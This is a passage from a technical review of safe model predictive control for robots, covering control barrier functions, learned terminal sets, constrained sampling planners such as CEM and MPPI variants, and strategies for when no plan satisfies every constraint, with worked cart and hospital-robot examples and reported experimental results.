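At position 1 and speed 2, $h$ is 6. Accelerating would reduce it to 1, coasting would reduce it to 4, and braking would leave it at 6. With $\kappa=0.5$, the next value must be at least 3, which rules out accelerating, so the cart coasts. The planner with a terminal set accelerated at this point. The CBF makes the cart slow down earlier, and it comes to rest at position 9.

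Braking never reduces this $h$, so a cart that starts with $h\ge 0$ always has an action that meets the condition. This makes the planner recursively feasible without a separate terminal set. The states with $h\ge 0$ also form a control-invariant set, and requiring $h\ge 0$ only at the end of the plan gives the terminal constraint used earlier.

The guarantee depends on choosing a suitable $h$. If $h$ is the plain distance to the limit, $10-p$, the cart's action has no effect on the next value of $h$, only on the one after. For example, at position 6 and speed 4, the distance will fall from 4 to 0 in one step whatever the cart does. *Iterative Convex Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (2022) develops CBF constraints for systems with such delays and speeds up the computation by linearising the dynamics and constraints. The next table shows where the cart ends up with each function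 when the planner applies the condition to both steps of its plan.

| $\kappa$ | $h$ = distance to the limit | $h$ = distance from stopping point to limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dead end at position 6, speed 4 | rests at 10 |
| 0.25 | dead end at position 6, speed 3 | rests at 9 |
| 0.5 | rests at 9 | rests at 9 |
| 0.9 | rests at 1 | rests at 1 |

With the plain distance, $\kappa=0$ is the same as the ordinary position limit. At $\kappa=0.5$ the cart stops in time from this start, but only because the condition happens to make it brake early enough. At $\kappa=0.9$ both planners stop the cart at 1, because the smallest move forward from there would reduce $h$ from 9 to 8, below the required 8.1.

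Zeng and colleagues describe the same benefit for obstacle avoidance. An ordinary distance constraint has no effect until an obstacle comes within reach of the plan, so a robot with a short horizon reacts late. A CBF constraint can slow it down sooner. They also note that a high $\kappa$ is safer but may leave no feasible plan, while a low one leaves more plans but may not restrict the robot at all. That trade-off concerns a single planning problem; over a whole run, a low $\kappa$ can also cause infeasibility later. At position 3 and speed 3, for example, the distance-based condition with $\kappa=0.25$ still lets the cart coast, which leads to the dead end.

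Some controllers use a CBF to choose only the next action. Dzhumageldyev (2025) points out in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* that such controllers can become infeasible once the actions have limits, and that looking only one step ahead makes it harder to balance safety against performance. Putting the CBF into MPC helps with both problems, but the CBF constraints also exclude plans that would have performed better. The thesis uses reinforcement learning to adjust how strict these constraints are. Other researchers learn the barrier function itself from data.

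### When the terminal set is only approximately right

Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, design a planner for a terminal set that may contain errors. They first calculate, for many joint positions and directions of movement, the highest speed from which a robot arm can still stop within its joint limits. A neural network learns to predict this speed. The terminal set then consists of the states in which

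$$\text{joint speed}\le(1-\alpha)\times\text{predicted highest safe speed},$$

where $\alpha$ is a safety margin. For the cart at position 6, the highest safe speed is 2. A margin of 10% would lower the limit to 1.8 and exclude that speed.

A larger margin makes it more likely that the arm can stop from every state in the set, but the set may still not be control invariant. Suppose the cart's learned set is correct except that it omits both safe states at position 9, where the speed is 0 or 1. The cart behaves as before until it reaches position 6 at speed 2. Every two-step plan that leaves it able to stop now ends at position 9, outside the learned set. The planner therefore finds no feasible plan, even though the cart can still stop safely. Softening the terminal constraint would restore a solution, but it would also permit plans that end where the cart cannot stop.

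Receding-constraint MPC uses the previous plan to constrain the next one. If the previous plan was inside the learned set at step $r$, the next plan can be inside it at step $r-1$, because the machine has moved one step closer to that point. The planner makes this a hard constraint and adds a soft constraint that the plan should also end in the set. The hard constraint moves one step closer to the present each cycle until a plan ends in the set again, and then it moves back towards the end of the plan.

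The cart's plan from position 3 ended at position 8 with speed 1, a state in the learned set. So at position 6, only the first predicted state has to be in the set, and the cart brakes and arrives at 8. From there the planner finds a plan that passes through 9 and ends at rest at 10, back inside the set.

The 2023 paper claims recursive feasibility if the machine can return to the set from any state in it within the horizon. Lunardi and colleagues (2026) correct this. At each cycle, the soft constraint tests only one length of return, which grows as the hard constraint recedes. If different states need returns of different lengths, the planner may switch to another state before the constraint tests the right length, and so never find a return. The corrected theorem requires a single number of steps, no greater than the horizon, that works for every state in the set, and an exact penalty on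 the soft constraint.

Designers can rarely verify this condition for a learned set, so the planner also has an abort procedure. When the hard constraint has receded to the start of the plan, a separate computation searches for a path that brings the arm to rest. The arm stays safe if it can stop from every state in the learned set and the computation finishes in time.

Lunardi and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a simulated arm with three joints. The target was near the first joint's limit, and the horizon was 35 steps of 5 ms. Each planner started from the same 100 random positions. A run failed if the arm violated a constraint.

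| Planner | Completed, 2% margin | Aborted | Failed | Completed, 10% margin | Aborted | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 69 | – | 31 | 69 | – | 31 |
| Soft terminal set | 69 | – | 31 | 69 | – | 31 |
| Soft terminal set with abort | 70 | 11 | 19 | 70 | 22 | 8 |
| Hard terminal set with abort | 70 | 8 | 22 | 70 | 21 | 9 |
| Receding constraint with abort | 77 | 18 | 5 | 77 | 20 | 3 |

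The soft terminal set alone prevented no failures. Adding the abort procedure prevented many, and the receding constraint prevented more and increased the number of completed tasks. The methods differed less with the larger margin. On completed tasks, the extra constraints raised the average cost by less than 0.05%.

The aborts in the receding design depended on the simulation using late results as if they had arrived on time. The arm had only one 5 ms step to find its stopping path, but the computation took up to 80 ms. The planners with a terminal set had up to 34 steps, or 170 ms, and their computations took at most 130 ms. The normal planning cycle of the receding design would have taken an estimated 3.95 ms, which is within the 5 ms step.

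*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) solves several planning problems at once, each requiring the arm to be in the learned set at a different step. The planner then uses the solution that is in the set at the latest step. In 500 runs per planner with a 15% margin, it completed 11.6 percentage points more tasks than the receding constraint, with 0.6 points fewer failures. With a 2% margin, it completed 4 points more tasks but also failed 1.8 points more often. At that margin, 91% of its attempted aborts failed, compared with 37% at the 15% margin, so the abort procedure was unreliable when the learned set included too many states from which the arm could not stop.

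Lunardi and colleagues (2026) then tested how close a learned set came to being invariant. For an arm with four moving joints, they sampled 100,000 states near the edge of the set, where errors are most likely. Ordinary control invariance failed at 0.91% of these states, the condition in the corrected receding-constraint theorem at 0.69%, and a weaker condition that is enough for the parallel method at 0.02%. None of the guarantees strictly applied to this set, although the parallel method's came much closer. In simulation, the receding planner with a 45-step horizon failed in fewer than 2% of runs when the margin was above 30%.

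By then, a faster solver had largely removed the timing problem. It computed the stopping path in 1.71 ms on average and within 5 ms in 99.76% of cases. The researchers also ran the receding planner on a real six-joint arm. The arm followed a handheld box as a person moved it towards obstacles, and it broke no limits. However, because of friction in the joints, each plan started from the state predicted by the previous plan instead of the measured one, so the test left out MPC's usual correction from new measurements. About 8% of the planning cycles took longer than the 10 ms available.

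## How do sampling planners enforce constraints?

A sampling planner draws many random action sequences, predicts where each one leads and builds its plan from those that score well. Two common versions are the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Their basic forms only maximise a score, so the designer has to decide where in the algorithm to add any constraints.

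### CEM and MPPI

CEM keeps a mean and a spread for every action in the plan and improves them in rounds:

1. Draw $N$ candidate sequences at random around the current means.
2. Run each one through the model and add up its predicted reward.
3. Keep the $k$ sequences with the highest totals, the elites.
4. Replace the means and spreads with those of the elites, and return to step 1.

After a set number of rounds, the planner returns the best sequence or the final mean.

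MPPI uses all the samples instead of only the elites:

1. Take the previous plan and drop the action that the robot has already carried out.
2. Draw $N$ candidate sequences by adding random noise to this plan.
3. Run each one through the model to obtain its total predicted reward $R_i$.
4. Give each sequence the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau}}.$$

5. Average the sequences with these weights, and carry out the first action of the result.

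The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly the planner favours the best samples. If two sequences have rewards of 10 and 9, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.1, the better one receives more than 99.99%.

Both methods suit learned models because they need only predictions. A gradient-based optimiser needs the derivatives of the model and the constraints, and a neural network's derivatives can be misleading even where its predictions are good. A sampling planner can also use a discontinuous score, such as 0 for safe and 1 for a collision, and a graphics processor can compute thousands of predictions in parallel. *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method* described plain CEM as the state of the art for planning with neural-network models. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) notes that such planners can work well even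 with many control variables and rare rewards.

### Penalising unsafe samples

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the score of every sample that breaks a limit. In MPPI, a penalty of $W$ multiplies the sample's weight by $e^{-W/\tau}$. With $W=10$ and $\tau=1$, an unsafe sample keeps less than 0.005% of its weight. The drone planner in *MP-MPPI* (2026) works this way, so colliding paths have almost no effect on the plan.

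Giving every colliding sample the same penalty fails when all the samples collide, because the penalty cancels out of the weights and the planner averages the samples as if there were no obstacle. A penalty for each unsafe step avoids complete cancellation, because samples with fewer unsafe steps still get more weight. But with either penalty, the planner keeps drawing samples from the same places. *C-Free-Uniform* (2025) makes this criticism of penalties in cluttered surroundings, where few random paths are safe.

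Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues (2025), in *BC-MPPI*, replace the fixed penalty with a predicted probability. A neural network estimates the probability $P_i$ that a sample meets all the constraints, and the planner multiplies the sample's weight by $P_i$. Since

$$P_i\,e^{R_i/\tau}=e^{(R_i+\tau\ln P_i)/\tau},$$

this is the same as subtracting $-\tau\ln P_i$ from the reward. At a temperature of 1, a sample with only a 1% chance of being safe loses 4.6 points. If its reward is 5 points higher than that of a completely safe sample, it still receives more weight. The method therefore discourages violations without a hand-tuned penalty, but it doesn't exclude them.

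BC-MPPI was tested on a simulated drone that had to reach a target among 3 to 15 obstacles. A version with ordinary penalties never reached the target, but BC-MPPI did. In the most complex scenarios, it also had fewer collisions than a version that rejected unsafe samples. It ran more slowly than both alternatives.

The neural network itself predicted violations poorly, explaining only about 8% of the variation in their size on new data. Its inputs were 13 numbers for the initial state and 100 for the planned controls. A drone's own position, orientation and motion take up 13 numbers, so the network apparently received no obstacle positions. That makes it hard to know how much of the improvement came from its safety predictions.

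### Rejecting unsafe samples

A planner can instead discard every sample that is predicted to violate the limit. This makes the limit a hard constraint on the candidates, but the planner then needs a rule for what to do when no samples are left.

An early rule comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*. They changed how CEM chooses its elites:

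- If some samples are feasible, rank only those by reward and keep the best $k$. If there are fewer than $k$, keep them all.
- If none are feasible, rank all the samples by predicted safety cost and keep the $k$ lowest.

Suppose four samples have rewards of 10, 8, 5 and 3, with 2, 1, 0 and 0 predicted violations. With $k=2$, the rule keeps the last two. A penalty of one point per violation would give scores of 8, 7, 5 and 3 and keep the first two. When every sample is unsafe, the second part of the rule moves the search towards safer sequences, and later rounds may then find a feasible one. But if only one sample is feasible, it becomes the only elite. The fitted spread is then zero, so the search can't move away from that sequence.

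Wen and Topcu's *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had used a similar idea to search for policies whose expected cost stayed within a limit. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to action sequences inside MPC and replaced the expected cost with the highest cost predicted by any of several learned models. They also learned the constraint from data. The robot received only a signal that it had broken a limit, and a classifier learned to predict that signal. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, they report that their method committed far fewer violations than the methods they compared it with.

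Rejection becomes unreliable when safe samples are rare, and long plans make them rarer. Suppose a random sequence has an 80% chance of staying safe at each step. Its chance of staying safe for 25 steps is $0.8^{25}$, or about 0.4%. Out of 300 samples, about one will be safe on average, and there is a 32% chance that none will be. With 50 steps, the chance of finding any safe sample among 300 is only about 0.4%. The planner may then report that no safe plan exists when it has only failed to find one.

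### Changing where the samples come from

A planner can avoid some of this waste by sampling from a distribution that makes safe controls more likely. *Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance with Model Predictive Path Integral* (2025) does this for robots that have to avoid one another. Before sampling, the planner computes limits on the robot's velocity from the positions and motion of its neighbours. It then looks for the smallest change to the mean and spread of the random controls that makes a sampled control safe with a chosen probability.

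*CoRL-MPPI* (Dergachev, Pshenitsyn and colleagues, 2025) applies this adjustment to the first three steps of a 30-step plan. It draws half of its 1,500 samples around the previous plan and half around the actions of a policy trained to cooperate with other robots. In simulations with up to 96 two-wheeled robots, every run succeeded without a collision. An earlier planner without the learned policy succeeded in 92–100% of runs, depending on the layout.

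The learned policy also made the planner less dependent on the number of samples. Cutting samples from 1,500 to 250 increased delays by about 5–6%, compared with 28–30% for the earlier planner. The policy could not replace the planner, because on its own it had collisions in 28–92% of runs. The adjusted sampling still allows a small risk at each step. With simulated cars instead of two-wheeled robots, the full method had collisions in 3% of runs in one layout.

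### Why the average of two safe plans can be unsafe

MPPI has a further problem even when every sample is safe. Suppose an obstacle two metres wide stands directly in front of the hospital robot. One sampled plan passes 1.5 m to the left of its centre, and another passes 1.5 m to the right. Both are safe and have the same reward, so MPPI gives them equal weight. If the robot's position depends linearly on its actions, averaging the actions also averages the paths:

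$$\tfrac12(-1.5)+\tfrac12(1.5)=0.$$

The averaged plan goes straight into the middle of the obstacle.

A small difference in reward doesn't prevent this. If the left-hand plan has weight $w$, the average passes $1.5(2w-1)$ metres to the left of the centre. This is more than one metre only if $w$ is above $5/6$, so the left-hand weight must be more than five times the right-hand one. The left-hand reward must then be higher by more than $\tau\ln 5$, or about 1.6 times the temperature. A low temperature makes a collision less likely but cannot help when the two rewards are equal.

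Any gradual change from the left-hand plan to the right-hand one passes through plans that cross the obstacle. CEM can have the same difficulty if its elites include plans on both sides, because their mean lies in between. To avoid executing this mean, Liu and colleagues return the elite with the highest reward.

Another remedy is to plan for each side of an obstacle separately. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes an optimisation-based planner that does this for every combination of sides, so four obstacles require $2^4=16$ planning problems. The paper trains a network to propose one promising combination, which reduces this to at most two problems per cycle.

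Planners that keep several routes open can take longer to reach the goal. In *Uncertainty Guided Exploratory Trajectory Optimization for Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026), two existing planners of this kind succeeded more often than MPPI in cluttered surroundings. In open space, however, MPPI reached the goal sooner because it settled on one route while the others spent time exploring alternatives.

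### PECTS: replacing the unsafe start of a plan

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) combines hard constraints with a way to repair unsafe samples. Its planner, PECTS, is not given the robot's dynamics, the reward or the location of safe states in advance. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and PECTS learns everything else from experience.

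The model is an ensemble of neural networks trained on different selections of the same data. Each network predicts the mean and spread of the next state and reward. The spread represents random disturbances, while disagreement between the networks shows where data are scarce.

Another network learns a control barrier function (CBF), the function $h$ that limits how fast the robot may approach danger. Training penalises low values of $h$ at safe states, high values at unsafe ones, and failures of the barrier condition along the paths the robot has taken. The network's design keeps $h$ between $-1$ and $1$ and caps its slope at a chosen value $L$ (1 in the experiments).

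The slope limit allows PECTS to include a margin for uncertainty without extra sampling. If the predicted next state has mean $\mu$ and total variance $v$, the expected value of $h$ is at least $h(\mu)-L\sqrt v$. PECTS therefore requires

$$\Gamma=h(\mu)-\kappa h(s)-L\sqrt v\ge 0,\qquad \kappa=0.95.$$

Suppose $h$ is now 0.40. The next value must be at least 0.38, so a predicted value of 0.39 would normally pass. If $\sqrt v$ is 0.02, the guaranteed expected value is 0.37, and PECTS treats the step as unsafe. If the prediction is more certain, with a $\sqrt v$ of 0.005, the same step passes.

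A planning cycle then works as follows:

1. PECTS draws a batch of smooth action sequences around the previous plan.
2. It simulates each sequence several times in parallel. At every step, each simulation uses a randomly chosen network from the ensemble.
3. If any simulation of a sequence breaks the condition at some step, PECTS replaces all its actions up to that step with the start of a safe sequence from the same batch. It keeps the later actions and continues from the new predicted states.
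4. It moves the centre of the search to the MPPI average, draws and checks a second batch, and carries out the first action of the best sequence in that batch.

The replacement in step 3 reduces the problem of rare safe samples. If 80% of sequences pass each step, about 240 of 300 remain safe, and their beginnings replace those of the other 60 before the next step. This keeps the batch at 300 over 25 steps, whereas rejection would shrink it, but repeated copying can leave many sequences with the same first action. In step 4, Kaypak and colleagues use the MPPI average only to guide the search and execute a single checked sequence, because an average of safe plans may be unsafe.

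If every sequence in a batch fails at the same step, PECTS moves the search back to zero actions and tries again. After five failed attempts, it enters a recovery mode that ignores the reward, drops the hard constraint, and maximises the expected sum of the margins $\Gamma$, giving more weight to earlier steps. The resulting action should move the robot towards safety but is not guaranteed to keep it safe.

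### How likely is PECTS to leave the safe set?

Kaypak and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that $h$ becomes negative within $K$ steps. Let $h_0$ be its current value, and let $\sigma$ bound the random variation of $h$ in one step. For normally distributed disturbances, the bound is

$$P_{\text{exit}}\le B\!\left(\frac{\kappa^K h_0}{\delta},\,\frac{\sigma\sqrt{S}}{\delta}\right)+K e^{-\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

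where

$$B(x,y)=\left(\frac{y^2}{x+y^2}\right)^{x+y^2}e^x,\qquad S=\frac{1-\kappa^{2K}}{1-\kappa^2}.$$

The first term covers many small disturbances that add up, and the second covers the chance that a single disturbance pushes $h$ more than $\delta$ below its expected value. The bound holds for any positive $\delta$, so one can try several values and use the lowest result.

An earlier version of the bound requires a fixed limit on how far $h$ can fall below its expected value. Since $h$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, that limit is 2, far more than a normal disturbance would cause. With the noise from the paper's tests on a two-wheeled robot and $h_0=0.05$, the earlier bound is about 96% over 25 steps, while the new one is about 6.5%. Over 50 steps (one second), the new bound rises to about 74%. By then, the barrier condition allows $h$ to fall to 8% of its starting value, so even a small disturbance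 could make it negative.

The bound is guaranteed only if the robot starts where $h\ge0$, every state with $h\ge0$ is really safe, and the barrier condition holds for the real robot at every step. If the learned model has errors, the barrier condition is certain to hold only when the margin $\Gamma$ is large enough to cover them. During training, nobody knows how large those errors are. Kaypak and colleagues calculated the bounds in their tests from the true distribution of disturbances, which the simulator supplied.

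### Results for PECTS

The tests used three simulated robots: a two-wheeled robot, a car and a robot controlled by its acceleration. Each had to follow a circular path between two walls, and also drive to a goal among obstacles. The plans covered only 0.5 to 0.8 seconds.

The researchers compared PECTS with three methods that learn a policy without planning: PPO-Lag, CPO and CUP. A fourth method, PETS+SC, also plans with an ensemble but subtracts 1,000 points for every state that a learned classifier labels unsafe. The two planners trained for 500 episodes and the other methods for 5,000. Each method then completed 1,000 test episodes per task, 200 with each of five trained versions. The table gives the average reward on the circle task and the success rate on the goal task, followed by the share of episodes without a violation.

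| Robot and task | PECTS | PETS+SC | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-wheeled, circle | 1195; 100% safe | 1275; 100% safe | 1234; 97.9% safe |
| Two-wheeled, goal | 99.9%; 100% safe | 90.8%; 100% safe | 89.8%; 94.5% safe |
| Car, circle | 1154; 100% safe | 1239; 89.5% safe | 1262; 94% safe |
| Car, goal | 98.0%; 100% safe | 77.4%; 100% safe | 3.4%; 84.8% safe |
| Acceleration-controlled, circle | 1107; 100% safe | 1149; 100% safe | 1270; 100% safe |
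| Acceleration-controlled, goal | 100%; 100% safe | 99.5%; 100% safe | 99.3%; 86.4% safe |

PECTS was the only method that had no violations in any task. CPO was safe in 94.7–100% of episodes but often made little progress, and CUP was safe in 76.6–91%. If the 1,000 episodes were independent, zero violations in a task would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%.

The large penalty in PETS+SC also prevented all violations in five of the six tasks, the exception being the car on the circle. PETS+SC always earned a higher reward than PECTS on the circle. The two methods differ in both the form of the constraint and the use of a barrier function, so the comparison can't show which difference made PECTS safer.

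The results describe the robots after training. Early in training, PECTS often needed its recovery mode, and the paper doesn't report how many violations occurred then. The safety sensor also relied on some prior knowledge. For the acceleration-controlled robot, it enlarged the robot's outline in proportion to the square of its approach speed. This marked states as unsafe if the robot was moving too fast to stop, so the barrier function didn't have to learn stopping distances from collisions alone.

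### Correcting actions before scoring them

Another approach places a filter after the planner. The filter changes an unsafe action to a nearby safe one, often with a control barrier function (CBF) condition. If the planner does not model the filter, it scores a motion that the robot will not carry out.

Suppose the hospital robot can take a shortcut past a patient in 3 seconds or a detour in 4. The planner chooses the shortcut, but the filter slows the robot down near the patient, and the trip takes 6 seconds. A planner that applied the filter to its predictions would have scored the shortcut at 6 seconds and chosen the detour. The mismatch can also recur in every cycle, with the planner speeding the robot up and the filter slowing it down. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) lists degraded performance, repeated interventions and oscillating controls among the consequences of this mismatch.

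The planner applies the same safety filter at every step of every sampled path, and again to the action the robot executes. MPPI therefore compares motions that already include the safety corrections. The final check also catches an unsafe average of the sampled actions, although the robot may then stop in front of the obstacle instead of going around it.

The earlier planner GS-MPPI also filters its samples, but it combines the barrier functions of all obstacles into one smooth function:

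$$h_\rho=-\frac1\rho\ln\sum_j e^{-\rho h_j}.$$

The combined value is always lower than the smallest $h_j$. When two obstacles are equally close, it is lower by at least $\ln 2/\rho$, which can make the filter treat a gap as blocked even though the robot would fit. In one test, both barrier functions had a value of 0.606 in the middle of the gap. With $\rho=1$, the combined value was $0.606-0.693=-0.087$, so the filter treated the gap as blocked, but with $\rho=2$ it treated the gap as open. Drawing more samples doesn't help when the filter blocks the gap, because it keeps all of them out of the gap.

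Exact-Safe MPPI uses the smallest barrier value itself. Its filter enforces the conditions for all obstacles whose barrier values are close to the smallest, since avoiding only the nearest obstacle could steer the robot into another. The filter can relax a condition, with a penalty, while the robot is inside the safe set, but not when it is at the edge.

Coker and Cui ran GS-MPPI 4,400 times with different gaps and values of $\rho$. In the 1,050 runs where the formula predicted a closed gap, the robot never got through. It got through in 86% of the 350 runs where the gap was barely open, and in all of the remaining 3,000. Exact-Safe MPPI could pass through gaps that the smooth function had closed, and neither planner broke a safety limit in these tests.

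On a map with nine constraints, Exact-Safe MPPI again had no violations. GS-MPPI had none for $\rho$ up to 50, but 34 at $\rho=200$ and 53 at $\rho=1{,}000$, where numerical errors became a problem. Enforcing only the most restrictive constraint in the exact filter also caused violations. The safety proof assumes that the filter always finds a permitted action and corrects it continuously. A real controller updates at intervals, so the proof doesn't directly cover it.

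Parwana, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BR-MPPI*, change the samples in a different way. An ordinary CBF condition sets a minimum for the next barrier value. BR-MPPI instead requires, for each obstacle $i$,

$$h_i(s_{k+1})=\kappa_{i,k}\,h_i(s_k),$$

and lets the planner search over $\kappa_{i,k}$ along with the robot's actions. After drawing random values, the planner moves them to the nearest combination that satisfies an approximation of all these equations. The robot can approach one obstacle quickly and another slowly, so a designer doesn't have to choose one $\kappa$ for every situation.

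Near an obstacle, the score favours values of $\kappa$ above 1, which increase the distance from it. The score does not enforce this, so a sampled path can still enter an obstacle, and the method has no formal safety guarantee.

In one comparison, BR-MPPI found a route through narrow gaps with 1,000 samples, while plain MPPI needed 20,000 to find a similar route. Parwana and colleagues also compared BR-MPPI with four other safety-oriented versions of MPPI, including GS-MPPI, on five simulated robots. In 100 trials per robot, BR-MPPI reached the goal 87–100% of the time and was the only method with no unsafe trial on any robot. It took 26 to 145 ms to compute each command, longer than GS-MPPI.

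GS-MPPI's violations are compatible with its having none in Coker and Cui's gap tests. Parwana and colleagues explain that it can lose its guarantee when the corrected action exceeds what the motors can deliver. Exact-Safe MPPI's filter also optimises without motor limits, so it could have the same problem.

In a test, BR-MPPI flew a real drone through a corridor that plain MPPI could not enter. The researchers also replaced exact distance calculations with a neural network that had learned the robot's shape. This cut computing time by more than half on each of three simulated robots. Two of the robots still had no collisions, but collisions for the two-wheeled robot rose from 0 to 11 in 100 trials, although the planner and its settings were unchanged.

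## What should the planner do when no plan meets every constraint?

A planner with hard constraints sometimes finds no plan that meets them all, but the machine still needs a command for the next time step. The best response depends on why the planner found no such plan.

### Three causes

The constraints may be impossible to satisfy together. If a bed blocks most of a corridor, the hospital robot cannot both pass it and stay half a metre away. Safety limits can also conflict with actuator limits, as when avoiding a collision requires more braking force than the motors can deliver. For linear systems whose controllers use control barrier functions (CBFs), *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that certify in advance that safety and actuator limits are compatible throughout a region of states.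 Other tests identify conflicts that retuning the barrier condition cannot remove.

The search may also have missed a feasible plan. Unlike a solver for a convex problem, a sampling planner can't prove that no feasible plan exists. It may only need more samples or a better distribution to draw them from.

Third, a disturbance may have pushed the system to a state from which no plan is feasible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) describes an agent that estimates the range of possible disturbances from its own data, so a later disturbance can fall outside that range. In *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025) start from a guarantee that holds only if moving obstacles never restrict the robot more than it predicted. They note that this assumption often fails in traffic and other surroundings. A planning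 mistake, like the one that led the cart into its dead end, can also leave the machine with no feasible plan.

### Stopping or switching to a backup controller

Stopping is a good response if the robot can stop at once and is safe at rest. A slow hospital robot in an empty corridor meets both conditions, but a car in a motorway lane may meet neither.

*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated body approaching a forbidden region. A body moving at speed $v$ with maximum deceleration $A$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2A)$ to stop. With $A=1.2$, that is 0.82 units from speed 1.4 and 1.67 units from speed 2. When the region was 1.6 units away, the planner kept the body out of it at speed 1.4 but not at speed 2. When the region was 0.6 units away, the planner could not keep the body out even at speed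 1.4.

Some machines cannot stop, including a rocket's upper stage, which needs a control signal at every step. *Autonomous Upper Stage Guidance with Robust Splash-Down Constraint* (2022) relaxes only the limit on heating, which it identifies as the only constraint that could make its planning problem infeasible.

A backup controller is a prepared manoeuvre, such as braking and pulling over. According to *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), the robot must check the backup path against where obstacles will be at each future moment, and the path must end in a state from which the robot can stay safe. A path that ends with the robot stopped in front of an approaching vehicle fails this test.

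The remainder of the last feasible plan can also serve as a backup. If a feasible plan exists but the search failed to find it, and the system and its surroundings have behaved as the model predicted, the old plan is still safe. The old plan may no longer be safe after an unexpected disturbance.

### Minimising the total violation

The planner can instead soften the state limits and look for the plan with the smallest total violation. This always produces a command, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* points out that the machine may still break its limits.

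Minimizing a total also doesn't determine which limit the machine breaks. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) separates negotiable requirements from non-negotiable ones and finds the smallest total relaxation of the negotiable ones. Several plans can share this minimum. If the hospital robot has two negotiable requirements and must relax them by two units in total, it could relax either one by two units or both by one unit each, and it would behave differently in each case.

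### Relaxing constraints in order of priority

A priority order removes part of this ambiguity. Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, begin with the set $P_1$ of plans that meet the most important constraints. At each lower level $i$, they keep only the plans that violate that level's constraints least:

$$P_i=\arg\min_{p\in P_{i-1}} V_i(p),$$

where $V_i$ is a weighted sum of squared violations. If all the constraints are compatible, every $V_i$ reaches zero and the result is the ordinary set of feasible plans. If they conflict, a large improvement at a lower level cannot justify even a small sacrifice at a higher one. Weights still decide between constraints on the same level. The usual division into hard and soft constraints is the case with two levels.

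Their example is a simulated car with constraints ranked in six levels. The steering angle limit comes first because the car cannot exceed it. The limits on tyre slip come second because breaking them would risk losing control, followed by the edges of the road and then three obstacles in order of importance. The planner looked 30 steps of 10 ms ahead and resolved the conflicts within one step. Computing time rose with the number of conflicts, and Arnström and Garofalo report that existing solvers for ordered constraints would have been too slow.

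Quan and colleagues keep collision avoidance as a hard constraint and soften only constraints that the designer has marked as adjustable. Their planner first computes how much to relax those constraints, then plans with the relaxed limits. To save time, they train a neural network to approximate the first step. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) describes a related method for driving, in which the designer lists permitted relaxations, starting with those that affect only low-priority constraints. A network predicts whether each relaxation would make the problem feasible, so the choice of relaxation depends on another learned prediction.

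### Leading the system back to the feasible region

After a disturbance, the planner should also return the machine to a state from which the hard problem has a solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) shows why ordinary softening doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the hospital robot's plan meets every limit except at step 3, where it brings the robot to 0.45 m from a person, which is 5 cm too close. One cycle later, the rest of that plan still contains the 5 cm violation, now at step 2. The planner can find a plan at least as good, but the total violation doesn't have to fall. The planner might therefore keep postponing the violation without ever reaching a state from which the hard problem has a solution.

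One solution is to make the limit slightly stricter at each later step of the plan. If the required distance starts at 50 cm and grows by 1 cm per step, it is 53 cm at step 3, so a distance of 45 cm needs 8 cm of slack. One cycle later, the same state is at step 2, where the requirement is 52 cm and the slack is 7 cm. Continuing the old plan therefore reduces the slack, and the best new plan needs no more slack than that.

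For one state constraint, the planner computes

$$h_{\text{PB}}(s)=\min_{a,\epsilon}\;\alpha\,\epsilon_H+\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\epsilon_k$$

subject to the model, the actuator limits and

$$c(s_k)\le-\Delta_k+\epsilon_k,\qquad h_f(s_H)\le\epsilon_H,\qquad \epsilon_k,\epsilon_H\ge0.$$

The margins $\Delta_k$ start at zero and grow along the plan. The function $h_f$ is a CBF for the end of the plan. Its sign is the opposite of that in the earlier examples, so a positive value means the plan ends outside the terminal set. Because every state limit has slack, this problem is feasible from any state.

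The planner does two computations in each cycle. The first finds the smallest slacks and can run while a learned policy proposes an action. The second holds those slacks fixed and looks for the permitted action closest to the proposal. An ordinary MPC planner can use the same method by minimising its usual cost in the second computation.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that $h_{\text{PB}}$ is itself a CBF, which they call a predictive control barrier function. Outside the set where it is zero, its value falls at every cycle, and the machine approaches that set. The set lies inside the feasible region of the original hard problem, so approaching it restores feasibility. The proof has several conditions:

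- The model is exact and continuous, and no further disturbances occur during recovery.
- The permitted actions form a closed, bounded set, and so do the states permitted by any finite amount of slack.
- The terminal set lies within the tightened limits, and permitted actions can reduce $h_f$ in a region around it.
- The weight $\alpha$ is large enough. When the plan moves forward, its old final state becomes an ordinary step and may add a violation to the sum. The fall in the terminal slack must outweigh this.
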